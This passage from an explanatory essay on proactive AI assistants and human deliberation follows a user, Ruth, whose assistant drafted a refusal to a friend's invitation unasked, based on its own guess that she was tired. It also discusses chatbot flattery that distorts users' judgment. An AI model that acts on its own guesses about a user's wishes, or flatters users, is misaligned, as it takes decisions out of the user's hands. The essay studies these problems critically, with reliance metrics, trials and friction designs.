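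The most informative trial outside medicine involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of them an AI drafting assistant for three months, then had everyone mark up a document without it. According to the newsletter The Signal, the lawyers who had used the assistant did 0.32 standard deviations better than the others. The gain was larger among senior lawyers, at 0.45. Junior lawyers benefited most while they had the assistant, but on average they kept none of that benefit. More of them than before did very well or very badly.

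Riva and colleagues note that call-centre workers also kept part of their gains when their AI assistant went down. That assistant had learned from the firm's best workers, so its suggestions were a kind of lesson. Ruth might likewise write a better refusal herself after reading a hundred warm, tactful ones, but she would have had no practice in deciding whether to refuse.

Studies that follow people for longer tend to lack a good comparison. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for people who had reached the major international contests. These contestants may have used AI differently, or they may be people who keep improving whatever tools they have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes research by Rani and colleagues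 in which, over several weeks, people became less accurate on new questions they answered just after using AI. The research had no comparison group without AI, so boredom could explain the decline.

Together, the experiments give good evidence that people learn less when an AI does the part of the work that teaches them. The evidence that people lose a skill they already have is much weaker, and the best trial, on patent lawyers, suggests the opposite for those with the most experience. Company data won't settle this soon. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current records of AI use show people using the skills they have but reveal little about whether they are forming new ones.

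### Almost nothing on personal judgment

These studies covered fractions, reading, code, patents and polyps. None tested whether people become worse at deciding how to live. The flattery experiments described earlier showed that a chatbot can make someone less willing to apologise, but they measured the effect of one conversation on one quarrel, not whether people became worse at handling quarrels.

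The effect on everyday judgment may be smaller. An assistant that answers invitations removes only some of Ruth's practice, because she still weighs other people's wishes against her own at work, at home and on the phone to her sister. She also had decades of experience before she began using it. But she rarely learns whether she chose well, so a slow decline in her judgment would be harder to spot than a doctor's or a programmer's.

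### The case for handing decisions over

The companies that sell assistants make a serious argument for them. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo writes that wealthy people have always had assistants who know their preferences, anticipate their needs, book their trips and manage their appointments. The average American household, by contrast, spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. AI could give everyone the help that only the rich could afford. A single parent with two jobs needs that help more than a banker does. Simo runs part of the company that sells it, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

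The comparison covers Tom's invitation too, since private secretaries have long declined dinners for their employers. A tired person without a secretary may leave a friend's message unanswered for a week and then feel too embarrassed to reply. A prompt, kind refusal is better than that. But a secretary can remind the employer that they cancelled on the same friend in the spring, and the employer knows that the secretary handles the invitations. Ruth's assistant didn't know that she had cancelled on Tom in the spring, and she had never asked it to handle her invitations.

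The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer a more radical defence of tools in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address where another person would recall it. They argue that the notebook does the same job as memory and so counts as part of Otto's mind. On this view, it makes little sense to complain that Otto has lost his memory to the notebook, and Ruth's assistant might likewise be part of how she thinks.

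However, they require that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without a second thought. They tentatively add a fourth condition, that he consciously accepted each entry at some point and recorded it for that reason. An assistant easily meets the first two. The third is awkward because people also follow bad suggestions when they trust a source without a second thought. That trust is harmless for Otto only because he wrote the entries himself. Ruth never accepted the claim that she was tired, and the owner of a Dot cannot even look up such a claim. So the argument applies much better to an assistant that stores its user's decisions than to one that acts on its own guesses.

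A simpler defence is that losing a skill one no longer needs does no harm. Lee and colleagues mention that Socrates objected to writing, the abbot Trithemius to printing, and teachers of arithmetic to calculators. Most people would not give up any of the three to get the old skills back. This defence works when the tool stays available and nothing else depends on the skill. Liu and colleagues doubt that even arithmetic always meets the second condition, since a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra.

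### Practical wisdom

The strongest argument against handing over personal decisions is that people learn to make them only through practice. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what a particular situation requires, came with experience. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applies this idea to technology in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Vallor argues that moral skills need repeated practice in real situations, so a technology that takes those situations away can leave people without the skills, even if it handles each case well. The paper's examples include automated weapons and robots that care for the old and sick.

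On this account, Ruth learned how much a supper matters by getting it wrong. At 25 she turned a friend down and heard the hurt in her voice. Another time she went out exhausted and was poor company. Each time, she could connect the result with the reasons she had weighed. If she approves a refusal her assistant drafted and Tom goes quiet, she still suffers the consequence, but she has no reasoning of her own to correct.

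The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises a similar argument about work, from a paper by Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues on how managers develop practical wisdom. The researchers expect managers under heavy time pressure to use AI as a shortcut, stop asking questions and gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves. Managers who must justify their decisions to others might instead improve their judgement, because they have to work out whatever the AI doesn't explain. This is a theory, and the researchers did not measure either effect.

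Lindebaum and colleagues' second case is also an objection to Vallor's argument, at least on a strict reading. People learn about friendship from novels, parents and blunt sisters as well as from their own mistakes, so an adviser who gives reasons might teach judgment too. The undergraduates who asked an AI for explanations did learn from it, as did the patent lawyers, who were writing for clients. But Ruth received a finished message. Only Tom might ask her to explain it, and the message already gives him a polite reason.

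Losing practice may also make people worse at checking the assistant. Lee and colleagues cite an old observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that if machines do the routine work and leave people the exceptions, people lose the practice they need to handle them. She called this an irony of automation. The programmers who had AI were weakest at finding errors, which is the skill they would need to supervise it.

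This worry does not apply to every skill. A taxi passenger who can't drive can still tell that the car has stopped outside the wrong hotel. Ruth could forget how to claim a refund and still see whether the $300 had arrived. But to recognise that turning Tom down was a mistake, she would need the same understanding of the friendship that she needed to decide well. If she lost that understanding, she would also lose the ability to notice such mistakes. Even weak evidence of this kind of loss is therefore worth taking seriously, though the difficulty of noticing it is not evidence that it occurs.

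### Which decisions are worth keeping

People can't practise everything, so it would help to know which tasks to keep doing themselves. John Danaher's *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018) finds no decisive objection to using AI assistants in general, and considers what each task is worth to the person. Some tasks matter only for their result, but others matter partly because the person does them, and handing those over loses something even if the result is perfect.

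Danaher draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's conditions for autonomy. To be autonomous, a person must be able to form goals and plan for them, have enough options to choose from, and be free from coercion and manipulation. An assistant can help with the first two conditions. Someone who no longer spends Saturday on paperwork has more time to pursue their own goals, and someone who learns of a cheaper flight has one more option.

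Leaving the television refund to the assistant does well on every count. Nobody's character depends on reading a shop's price-match policy, and Ruth ends up with more money to spend as she likes. She would have reason to worry only if the assistant favoured some shops to benefit its maker.

The result is different for Tom's invitation, though not as bad as critics of delegation might expect. One drafted refusal does not stop Ruth planning her life, and she could still have opened the message and accepted. Nobody was trying to manipulate her. But the draft made refusing much easier than any other option, for a reason she had not examined. If this happened with every invitation, the assistant would be deciding how much of her life she spends with friends, and Raz's first condition is about goals of that kind.

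The refusal is also a message between two people, and Danaher takes seriously the worry that outsourcing can damage relationships. Tom will take the warm thanks as a sign that Ruth stopped to think about him. He would have been right if she had read his message, decided to stay in and then asked the assistant to word the refusal nicely.

Whether losing practice matters depends on the person as well as the task. A local councillor who gets forty invitations a week, nearly all from organisations, could hand over most of the decisions about them and lose nothing of value. Ruth gets perhaps two a week, from people she has known for years, and deciding whether to go is part of being their friend.

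## How to measure a loss of deliberation

If Ruth gave less thought to each invitation than to the one before, the figures companies usually collect about an assistant would not show it, and some would probably improve.

### Why the usual figures can mislead

A company can easily measure how often users accept its suggestions, but this rate rises both when the suggestions improve and when people stop reading them. User satisfaction is also unreliable. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to the Claude conversations with the most potential to distort their judgment. Time saved is an even worse measure, because losing the minute Ruth might have spent thinking about Tom counts as a gain.

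School records from China show how much such figures can differ from what people can do alone. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, by Strömberg, Lei and Wu, followed 26,811 students for 30 months. After students took up generative AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished 30% faster, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. A homework app that tracked only scores and speed would have shown only improvement. The study compared students who started using AI at different times and did not assign AI at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the fall.

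Asking people how much they rely on an AI reveals only a little about how much they actually do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice (a correlation of 0.425).

*Offloading Score* (2026) improves on time saved as a measure. It estimates how many steps a person would have taken without AI and calculates the share that the AI spared them. Its first test involved 40 freelance programmers. If Ruth would have taken six steps to answer Tom unaided and took two with AI, her score would be 0.67. But she could get the same score for a shop refund, where she would lose nothing by skipping the steps.

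### Questions with a right answer

Psychologists who study advice often ask for an estimate, show the person some advice, and then ask again. The weight of advice is how far the person moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ruth guesses that a taxi to the airport will cost £40, her assistant says £60, and she settles on £55. She moved £15 of the £20 between her guess and the advice, so the weight is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean that she adopted it. The measure doesn't show whether she was right to move. If the fare turns out to be £42, she would have done better to keep her own guess.

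*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that take the right answer into account. Both start from a first answer that the person gives alone.

relative AI reliance = times the user switches to the right answer ÷ times the user starts wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = times the user keeps the right answer ÷ times the user starts right and the AI is wrong

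The table gives a worked example with 60 disagreements.

| First answers | Cases | What the user does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wrong, AI right | 40 | Switches in 30 | Relative AI reliance: 0.75 |
| User right, AI wrong | 20 | Holds firm in 8 | Relative self-reliance: 0.40 |

This user started with 20 right answers and finished with 38, but abandoned 12 of the 20 they had got right by themselves. A simple accuracy score does not measure that loss.

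The two scores are more informative together. Someone who switched in 70% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would score 0.70 and 0.30, which add up to 1. A total well above 1 suggests that a person can tell good advice from bad. The user in the example has a total of 1.15, so they are only slightly better at this than someone switching at random.

The same sum casts doubt on part of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict, which was wrong for half the reviews. People who saw only the verdict scored 29.6% for AI reliance and 71.9% for self-reliance. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But the two figures add up to 101.5%, barely above the 100% that people would score if they kept their first answer about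 70% of the time whatever the AI said. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the total rose to 108%.

These measures leave out every case where the user and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell then whether the user relied on the AI. People may be least careful in those cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion.

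The need for a first answer is a bigger obstacle. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, people answered alone before they saw the advice. Ruth had no first answer, because the draft reached her before Tom's message did. Asking her for one would make her do the thinking whose absence the researcher wanted to measure.

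A company could measure how much its assistant's suggestions change users' decisions by hiding a random one in ten of them. Trials of health apps such as HeartSteps randomised their prompts in a similar way. If users declined 70% of invitations when a drafted refusal appeared and 50% when it was hidden, the drafts would have added about 20 refusals per 100 invitations. This method also works for questions without a right answer. It can't show whether the extra refusals were mistakes, and users who are used to drafts may not behave like people who never had them, even when the drafts are hidden.

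### Questions without a right answer

Schemmer and colleagues' formulas count right and wrong decisions, so they don't work when nobody can say whether Ruth should have gone to supper. A researcher then has to use indirect signs of deliberation, all of which can mislead.

Before Ruth gets her assistant, a researcher could ask what matters most to her and later check whether her choices fit. If she put friends before rest in September and has declined most invitations since, she may be deliberating less. But people often state the values they would like to have, and someone who puts friends first may still have good reason to stay in on a particular Friday. Ruth may also have changed her priorities after careful thought, and this check would count that change as a loss of deliberation.

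A researcher can measure regret without a list of values by asking Ruth two weeks later whether she would make the same choice again. By then she may have heard about Tom's job. If she hasn't, she has nothing to regret. And if the assistant has gradually changed what she wants, that change will make her content with her quiet evenings. People also regret sensible decisions that turn out badly.

Someone who has deliberated should usually be able to give reasons. But an articulate person can make them up afterwards, and an experienced person may choose well by instinct and struggle to explain the choice. It would help to check where the reasons came from. For example, "I'd had a heavy week" repeats the assistant's notification, but "I cancelled on him in the spring, so I felt torn" doesn't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives this check some support,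 because people who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI more, and those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less.

In the film-question experiments, people with AI advice became much less willing to say "I don't know", which suggests another sign of lost deliberation. A researcher could count how often Ruth asks a friend for time to think. A fall might mean that she has stopped noticing her doubts, but it might also mean that she has better information or no longer puts off awkward replies.

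Finally, the researcher could record what share of decisions Ruth raised herself. This measure comes closest to capturing the step that proactive suggestions take over, but the share can fall even if her own behavior hasn't changed. If she raises ten matters a week and the assistant starts to raise ten others that she would have missed, her share drops from 100% to 50%. The number she raises is therefore a better measure than the share, though it gives little indication of how carefully she decides once a matter has come up.

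*Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a paper on emotional support from AI, combines several such signs. For each piece of guidance, it records whether the user freely requested or endorsed it, whether the user's goals shaped it, and whether the user assessed it and changed or rejected it where appropriate. Ruth endorsed her draft by sending it, but she did little to assess it, and her goals shaped it only if the assistant had guessed them correctly. According to the paper, measuring dependency and autonomy requires observations across many decisions and sessions.

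It makes sense to use several signs because they fail in different circumstances. If Ruth's wishes changed gradually, she would show no regret, but comparing her wishes with the values she stated in September would reveal the change. If she also stopped raising matters herself and could only repeat the assistant's reasons, it would be less likely that better information had changed her mind.

### Tests that grade the model

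Testing an AI model is much quicker than following its users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six behaviours that they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their own future deliberately. One language model wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. Another model graded the replies, starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

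| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information the user left out | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value the user holds | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Helps a student without giving the answer | 34% |
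| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as a partner or a professional | 33% |

The fourth behaviour is the most relevant to everyday judgment. The imaginary user asks the model to make a big decision, such as whether to leave a job, and promises to act on the answer. The user also gives reasons why the model should decide. Models typically expressed hesitation, then recommended something. Average scores ranged from 18% for xAI's models to 60% for Anthropic's. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

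The grades depend on a contested idea of what helps people. Some users would rather have a quick draft than a clarifying question. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, they disagreed a good deal, though the grading model matched their average rating better than individual raters matched one another. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test that put ten leading models through 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated users. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Human experts reviewed a sample, and their majority verdict matched the automated judge's 83% of the time.

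Both tests use simulated users, so their results show how models behave but can't show what happens to people. Both also grade a model's part in a conversation, but Ruth's assistant made its suggestion before any conversation began. A test closer to Ruth's case would give a model her calendar and Tom's message, then record whether it stayed silent, asked a question, or drafted a refusal. Developers could run such a test on every new model before release.

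### Signs in real conversations

Classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, can search real conversations for signs that people are handing over their judgment. Sharma and colleagues used language models as classifiers. One serious limitation they list is that they examined each conversation separately, so they could not see how one person's behaviour changed over time.

Suppose Ruth approves a hundred refusals drafted by her assistant over two years. A classifier might correctly rate each one as harmless. A loss of deliberation would appear only across the sequence, for example if she spent 40 seconds on the early drafts and three on the recent ones, or if she had stopped opening her friends' messages before approving the replies.

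A company could track such trends for each user, but people also speed up when they have learned that an assistant handles a task well. To interpret the trends, the company would have to compare them with how well the same people decide unaided. In a similar comparison, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who thought aloud in their conversations with an assistant tended to do better without it, while people who asked it directly tended to do worse. If the link held for personal decisions, it could provide a warning sign that is easy to monitor. But people who think aloud may simply be more capable or more interested to begin with, and a user who only taps Send writes nothing that could be classified.

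### A trial with three groups

A randomised trial could show whether assistants cause a loss of deliberation. Researchers would recruit adults who don't yet have a personal AI assistant and assign them to one of three groups for six months. The first group would get an assistant that makes suggestions without being asked. The second would get the same assistant, set to help only on request. The third would get no assistant. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of unrequested suggestions, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of having an assistant to ask.

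Everyone would also take tests without an assistant. In one possible test, participants deal with a small inbox that contains some invitations, a request for a favour and a bill with an odd charge. There is a right way to handle the bill. One invitation includes an easily missed clue, such as a friend's passing remark about their first week out of work. Participants reply and explain their reasons. Raters who don't know which group each participant is in then record, yes or no, whether the participant took the clue into account, so nobody has to decide whether accepting the invitation was right. The inbox would have to change each time, because participants would soon learn to look for clues.

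The researchers would test everyone before the trial to see where each person started. They would test them again after two and four months, with the assistant switched off for an hour, to see how they cope without their usual help. They would then take the assistants away and repeat the test a day later and two months later. A fall in scores that disappeared within those two months would suggest a lapse of attention or effort, which may be what happened to the Polish endoscopists. A fall that lasted would suggest deskilling. Scores could also rise, as they did for the students in Contractor and Reyes' experiment.

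Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) gave people the same standard tests of mental ability before and after a series of puzzles and exercises, which they did with or without ChatGPT. The study lasted seven weeks, but participants did only eight sessions of up to an hour each. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They found no overall difference between the types of chatbot they assigned. People who chose to use their chatbot more had worse social and emotional outcomes, but they may have differed from the start.

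Six months may still be too short, since the full fall in the Chinese students' entrance-exam results took about two years to appear.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that 60% of people without an assistant take the clue into account, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 50% among people with a proactive one. They choose a significance level of 5%, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. They also choose 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

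n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With these numbers,

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384

Slightly stricter versions of the formula give estimates as high as about 410, so the researchers should plan for about 400 people per group, or 1,200 in all. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 60% to 55%, would require about 1,530 people per group.

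Some people will also drop out. If a fifth do, the researchers must recruit 500 per group to finish with 400. Extra recruits don't help if the people who leave are more likely to notice the clue than those who stay. Suppose the proactive assistant has no effect, and 300 of its 500 users (60%) would notice the clue. If 100 users quit because they dislike the interruptions, and 80 of them would have noticed it, then only 220 of the remaining 400 (55%) would. The trial would show a five-point fall even though the assistant had no effect. The researchers should therefore keep testing people who stop using their assistant, and count them in the group they started in.

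Participants in the third group might get their own assistant, now that Muse is free. If a third of them did, and it affected them as much as it affected the proactive group, the gap between the two groups would shrink from 10 points to less than 7. The trial would then need about 870 people per group.

Some participants may object to the group they are assigned to. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment on a Hungarian university course. The ethics board and the student council had approved it, but many students still saw it as a major disruption and complained to the media and eventually to the state secretary for higher education. The organisers had to merge the test and control groups for the final exam. A trial of personal assistants could avoid some of this trouble by recruiting volunteers, putting no grades at stake, and offering everyone an assistant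 at the end.

### Privacy and company data

The trial would need a record of what the assistants suggested and what people did next. That record would include messages from people like Tom, who never agreed to take part. Removing names would not be enough, because a model can infer a good deal about a person from what remains. A safer approach would be for software on the participant's own account to measure what happened and send the researchers only the results, such as whether the person opened the original message and how long they took to reply. The researchers could not then check those results against the messages, so they would need a smaller group of volunteers willing to share the full text.

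Outside researchers could run the unaided tests, but they would struggle to do the rest without the company, because only the company can switch off proactive suggestions for a random group or see which suggestions the assistant considered but didn't show. But the company has a commercial interest in the result. Publishing the plan in advance and giving an independent university control of the analysis would make an unwelcome result harder to suppress.

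### Long trials already under way

The University of Tartu is running the largest relevant trial, in Estonia, with Stanford University and OpenAI. It involves nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months, according to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). Students take standard tests of abilities such as critical thinking and memory before, during and after their access to the AI. Other software tracks how each student's use changes, including how long they persist with a difficult problem. Apolitical's *AI Leap* confirms that the trial is randomised and combines the students' chat logs with standardised tests. This design comes close to answering the objection that single chats miss slow changes, because it links each student's conversations over time to separate tests. OpenAI supplies the product, helped to develop the measures and delivers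 the tests through ChatGPT, so the universities' independence will matter when the results appear.

Chen and Yu (2025) registered a second trial, *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, which would randomly assign people to groups with or without access to AI and give them cognitive tasks. It was due to end in June 2026, but its registry entry still described it as in development.

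Both trials concern learning or general mental ability, and neither compares proactive suggestions with help on request. The Estonian trial may show whether months of AI use make teenagers less persistent, but it was not designed to test whether an adult with an assistant gives less thought to a friend's invitation.

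## Ways to protect deliberation and what they cost

Ruth's assistant could have shown her Tom's message before its own draft. Reading the message would have taken her perhaps twenty seconds. This order is a mild form of friction, a deliberate delay, question or extra step that makes the user think before accepting a suggestion. Medicine and aviation used friction long before chatbots. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces friction to checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and the rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first.

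The table shows what six protective designs would have meant for Ruth.

| Design | What Ruth would see on Thursday |
|---|---|
| Her own view first | Tom's message and a box for her answer, then the assistant's suggestion |
| A delay | Tom's message at once, the draft ten minutes later |
| Advice on request | Tom's message and a button marked "Suggest a reply" |
| Several options with reasons | Accept, decline or propose another day, with a reason for each |
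| Questions in place of answers | "Would you like to see Tom this week?" |
| Initiative set by the user | Whatever she chose in September for messages from friends |

### The 2021 experiment on friction

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the first three designs. The researchers only simulated an AI, so that part is now dated, but later work on friction still builds on the study.

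The researchers analysed results from 199 Americans who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with its confidence level. Others faced one of three kinds of friction: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. Another group had no AI.

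| Share of answers that were correct | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, friction more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient and cut the share who followed the AI's choice from 64% to 48%. But people with friction still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

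Friction made no significant difference to accuracy over all the meals. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, the averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, finding the ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. So friction seems to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad. That trade-off would be worse with a more accurate AI, unless the mistakes friction prevented were the serious ones.

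The evidence that people disliked the designs that worked best is weaker than most summaries of the study suggest. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system again at 3.62 with friction and 3.78 without, and their trust at 3.72 with friction and 3.91 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people did find the systems with friction more complex. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly that participants who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. These correlations could mean that effective friction annoys people, or that people who trust a system readily are easier to mislead.

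Friction also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much each participant enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it most, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, a change that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier half of the task, which was finding the ingredient. Friction may give people time to think without making the thinking easier.

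The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer one for a personal assistant. The choice depends on the drawbacks of each in daily use.

### Thinking before the advice arrives

Asking users for their own view first is the most direct protection, because they deliberate before the assistant's answer can replace their own thinking. It is also the most tiresome, because users who have to compose an answer before seeing the assistant's have done most of the work it was supposed to save them. People may also stick to their first answer whether or not the AI is right, as they usually did in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues.

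A lighter version would ask Ruth only to choose a direction, such as yes, no or unsure, and leave the wording to the assistant. The "unsure" button may be the most valuable, since people rarely admit they don't know when they have AI advice in front of them.

A delay requires less effort from the user but gives them no particular reason to think. Participants in the 2021 study had a photograph to look at and nothing else to do for 30 seconds, but someone with a phone will open another app. A delay on a personal assistant would probably work better if it held back only the advice, so that Ruth could read Tom's message immediately and answer it herself if she liked. The assistant should also give the real reason for the delay. The study's message about processing the image was a pretence, which is acceptable in an experiment, but in a product it would mislead users in a small way every day.

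Showing advice only on request lets people think first, but they may not use the chance. When people in a study by Marcoccia and colleagues had to ask to see the AI's advice on film questions, most asked nearly every time and almost stopped saying "I don't know". The design clearly failed, at least with trivia. It also removes the main benefit of a proactive assistant, because people don't request advice about a price drop they haven't noticed.

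The last two designs could work together. An assistant could volunteer facts, such as that Tom has written or that the television is cheaper, but make recommendations only when asked. Ruth would still get her refund, with one extra tap.

### Reasons, questions and a declared point of view

Evidence suggests that explanations don't reliably help users spot bad advice, though designers often hope they will. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance, and can increase it by making people trust the system more. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't examine what it says.

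Offering several options, each with a reason, might protect deliberation better than one justified recommendation, because the reasons would support different choices. Nobody has shown this for personal decisions, and the Xiaohongshu study of feed options did not measure how carefully people chose. Several options also take longer to read than a single draft. Whoever writes the list still decides what is on it, so Ruth could weigh three reasons that seem fair without being reminded of the supper she cancelled in the spring.

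The 2026 paper on values tested an approach that adds no extra step. Writers relied less on the AI when it was presented as having values of its own. Ruth's assistant might include a line saying that it tends to put rest before social plans, so that she could treat its draft as she would her sister's opinion. This approach is more promising than the warnings about biased writing assistants described earlier, which made no difference. But relying less on an AI is an improvement only where its help was bad, and an assistant could declare its own leanings only if it could identify them.

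Questions leave more of the work with the user. In the Turkish school, hints did no measurable harm to pupils' later test results, while ready answers did. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which people practised fractions and then took a six-item test without AI. Some practised alone, some with an AI assistant, and others with the assistant plus rewards, metacognitive feedback (comments that draw attention to how they are thinking), or both. The feedback led people to hand less of the thinking to the assistant.

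That experiment was closer to a classroom than to everyday use. The researchers told participants beforehand that they would be tested without the assistant, which gave them a reason to practise properly. Ruth expects no such test, and she might be exasperated if she asked for a reply to Tom and got a question about what friendship means to her. A question can also steer someone as firmly as an answer. "Are you sure you're not too tired?" would probably have kept her at home just as well as the draft did.

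People can also bypass any of these measures. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes a writing interface that prompts people to reflect. In its main experiment, the researchers told paid participants not to use outside language models, but found that some had pasted in text that very probably came from one. Ruth can likewise copy Tom's message into another chatbot if her own assistant slows her down.

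### Letting users set how much initiative the assistant takes

People want different things from an assistant, so each user could choose their own settings. Muse users can already set how often it messages them, and Dots follow Custom Rules that their owners write. A more useful control would let users set different rules for different kinds of decision. Ruth might let the assistant claim refunds without asking, have it suggest hotels, and tell it not to draft a reply to a friend until she has opened the message. These rules correspond to different levels on the ten-point scale of automation, so a single slider marked "more" or "less" could not express them.

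The drawback is that somebody has to set the controls. In September Ruth didn't know that a drafted refusal would bother her, and few people return to a settings page after the first week. An assistant could learn from complaints, as the system by Xuan and colleagues does, but people don't complain about suggestions they accept without thinking. Most users will therefore end up with the default settings.

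The question will get harder as assistants move off the phone. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 papers on glasses that can sense what the wearer sees and hears, and lists proactive assistance under human control among seven directions for future research. Glasses could comment on Tom's invitation while he was still speaking, leaving very little time for a pause.

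### Matching friction to the stakes

Most suggestions don't warrant any friction. If an assistant makes 40 suggestions a day, a ten-second pause on each takes 400 seconds a day, or about 41 hours a year. If only three of them are consequential, pausing on just those takes 30 seconds a day, or about three hours a year. Applying the 30-second wait from the 2021 experiment to all 40 would take 20 minutes a day.

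The larger figure also understates the damage, because people stop noticing pauses when every action has one. Meta's executives gave the same reason for not requiring approval at every step. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore recommends friction "at critical decision points".

The assistant then has to identify those points, and it will make mistakes. Suppose it recognises 90% of the consequential suggestions and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On an average day, it pauses on 2.7 of the 3 consequential suggestions and 3.7 of the 37 others. The pauses still take only 64 seconds in total. But more than half of them are pointless, so the user learns to tap through them, and about 110 consequential suggestions a year arrive without a pause.

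It is easy to tell when an assistant should check with its user about some decisions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's rules for its models, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. Money, legal commitments and irreversible actions would all be sensible triggers for asking, and an assistant needs to know very little about its user to apply them.

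Tom's invitation has none of these features. It involves no money, and Ruth could write to him again on Friday morning. It matters because of the spring cancellation, Tom's state of mind, and how much Ruth cares about both. An assistant that can't weigh those things will treat the invitation as trivial. If it could weigh them, it would already be exercising the judgment that the pause was meant to leave to Ruth.

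The stakes may also depend on how often a choice is repeated. Staying in one Friday matters little, but doing it fifty times changes a person's social life, and a rule applied to each suggestion separately will never make the assistant pause. An assistant could instead watch for the pattern and tell Ruth that she has turned Tom down four times since May. This might be very useful to her, but it would also be another proactive suggestion, and the assistant would again be choosing which facts to mention.

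A cruder method avoids much of this. Ruth could name a few people and subjects at the start, and the assistant would always show her any messages from those people or on those subjects first and unedited. Her list would be incomplete, and out of date within a year, but she would have chosen it herself, and it would have caught Tom's message.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

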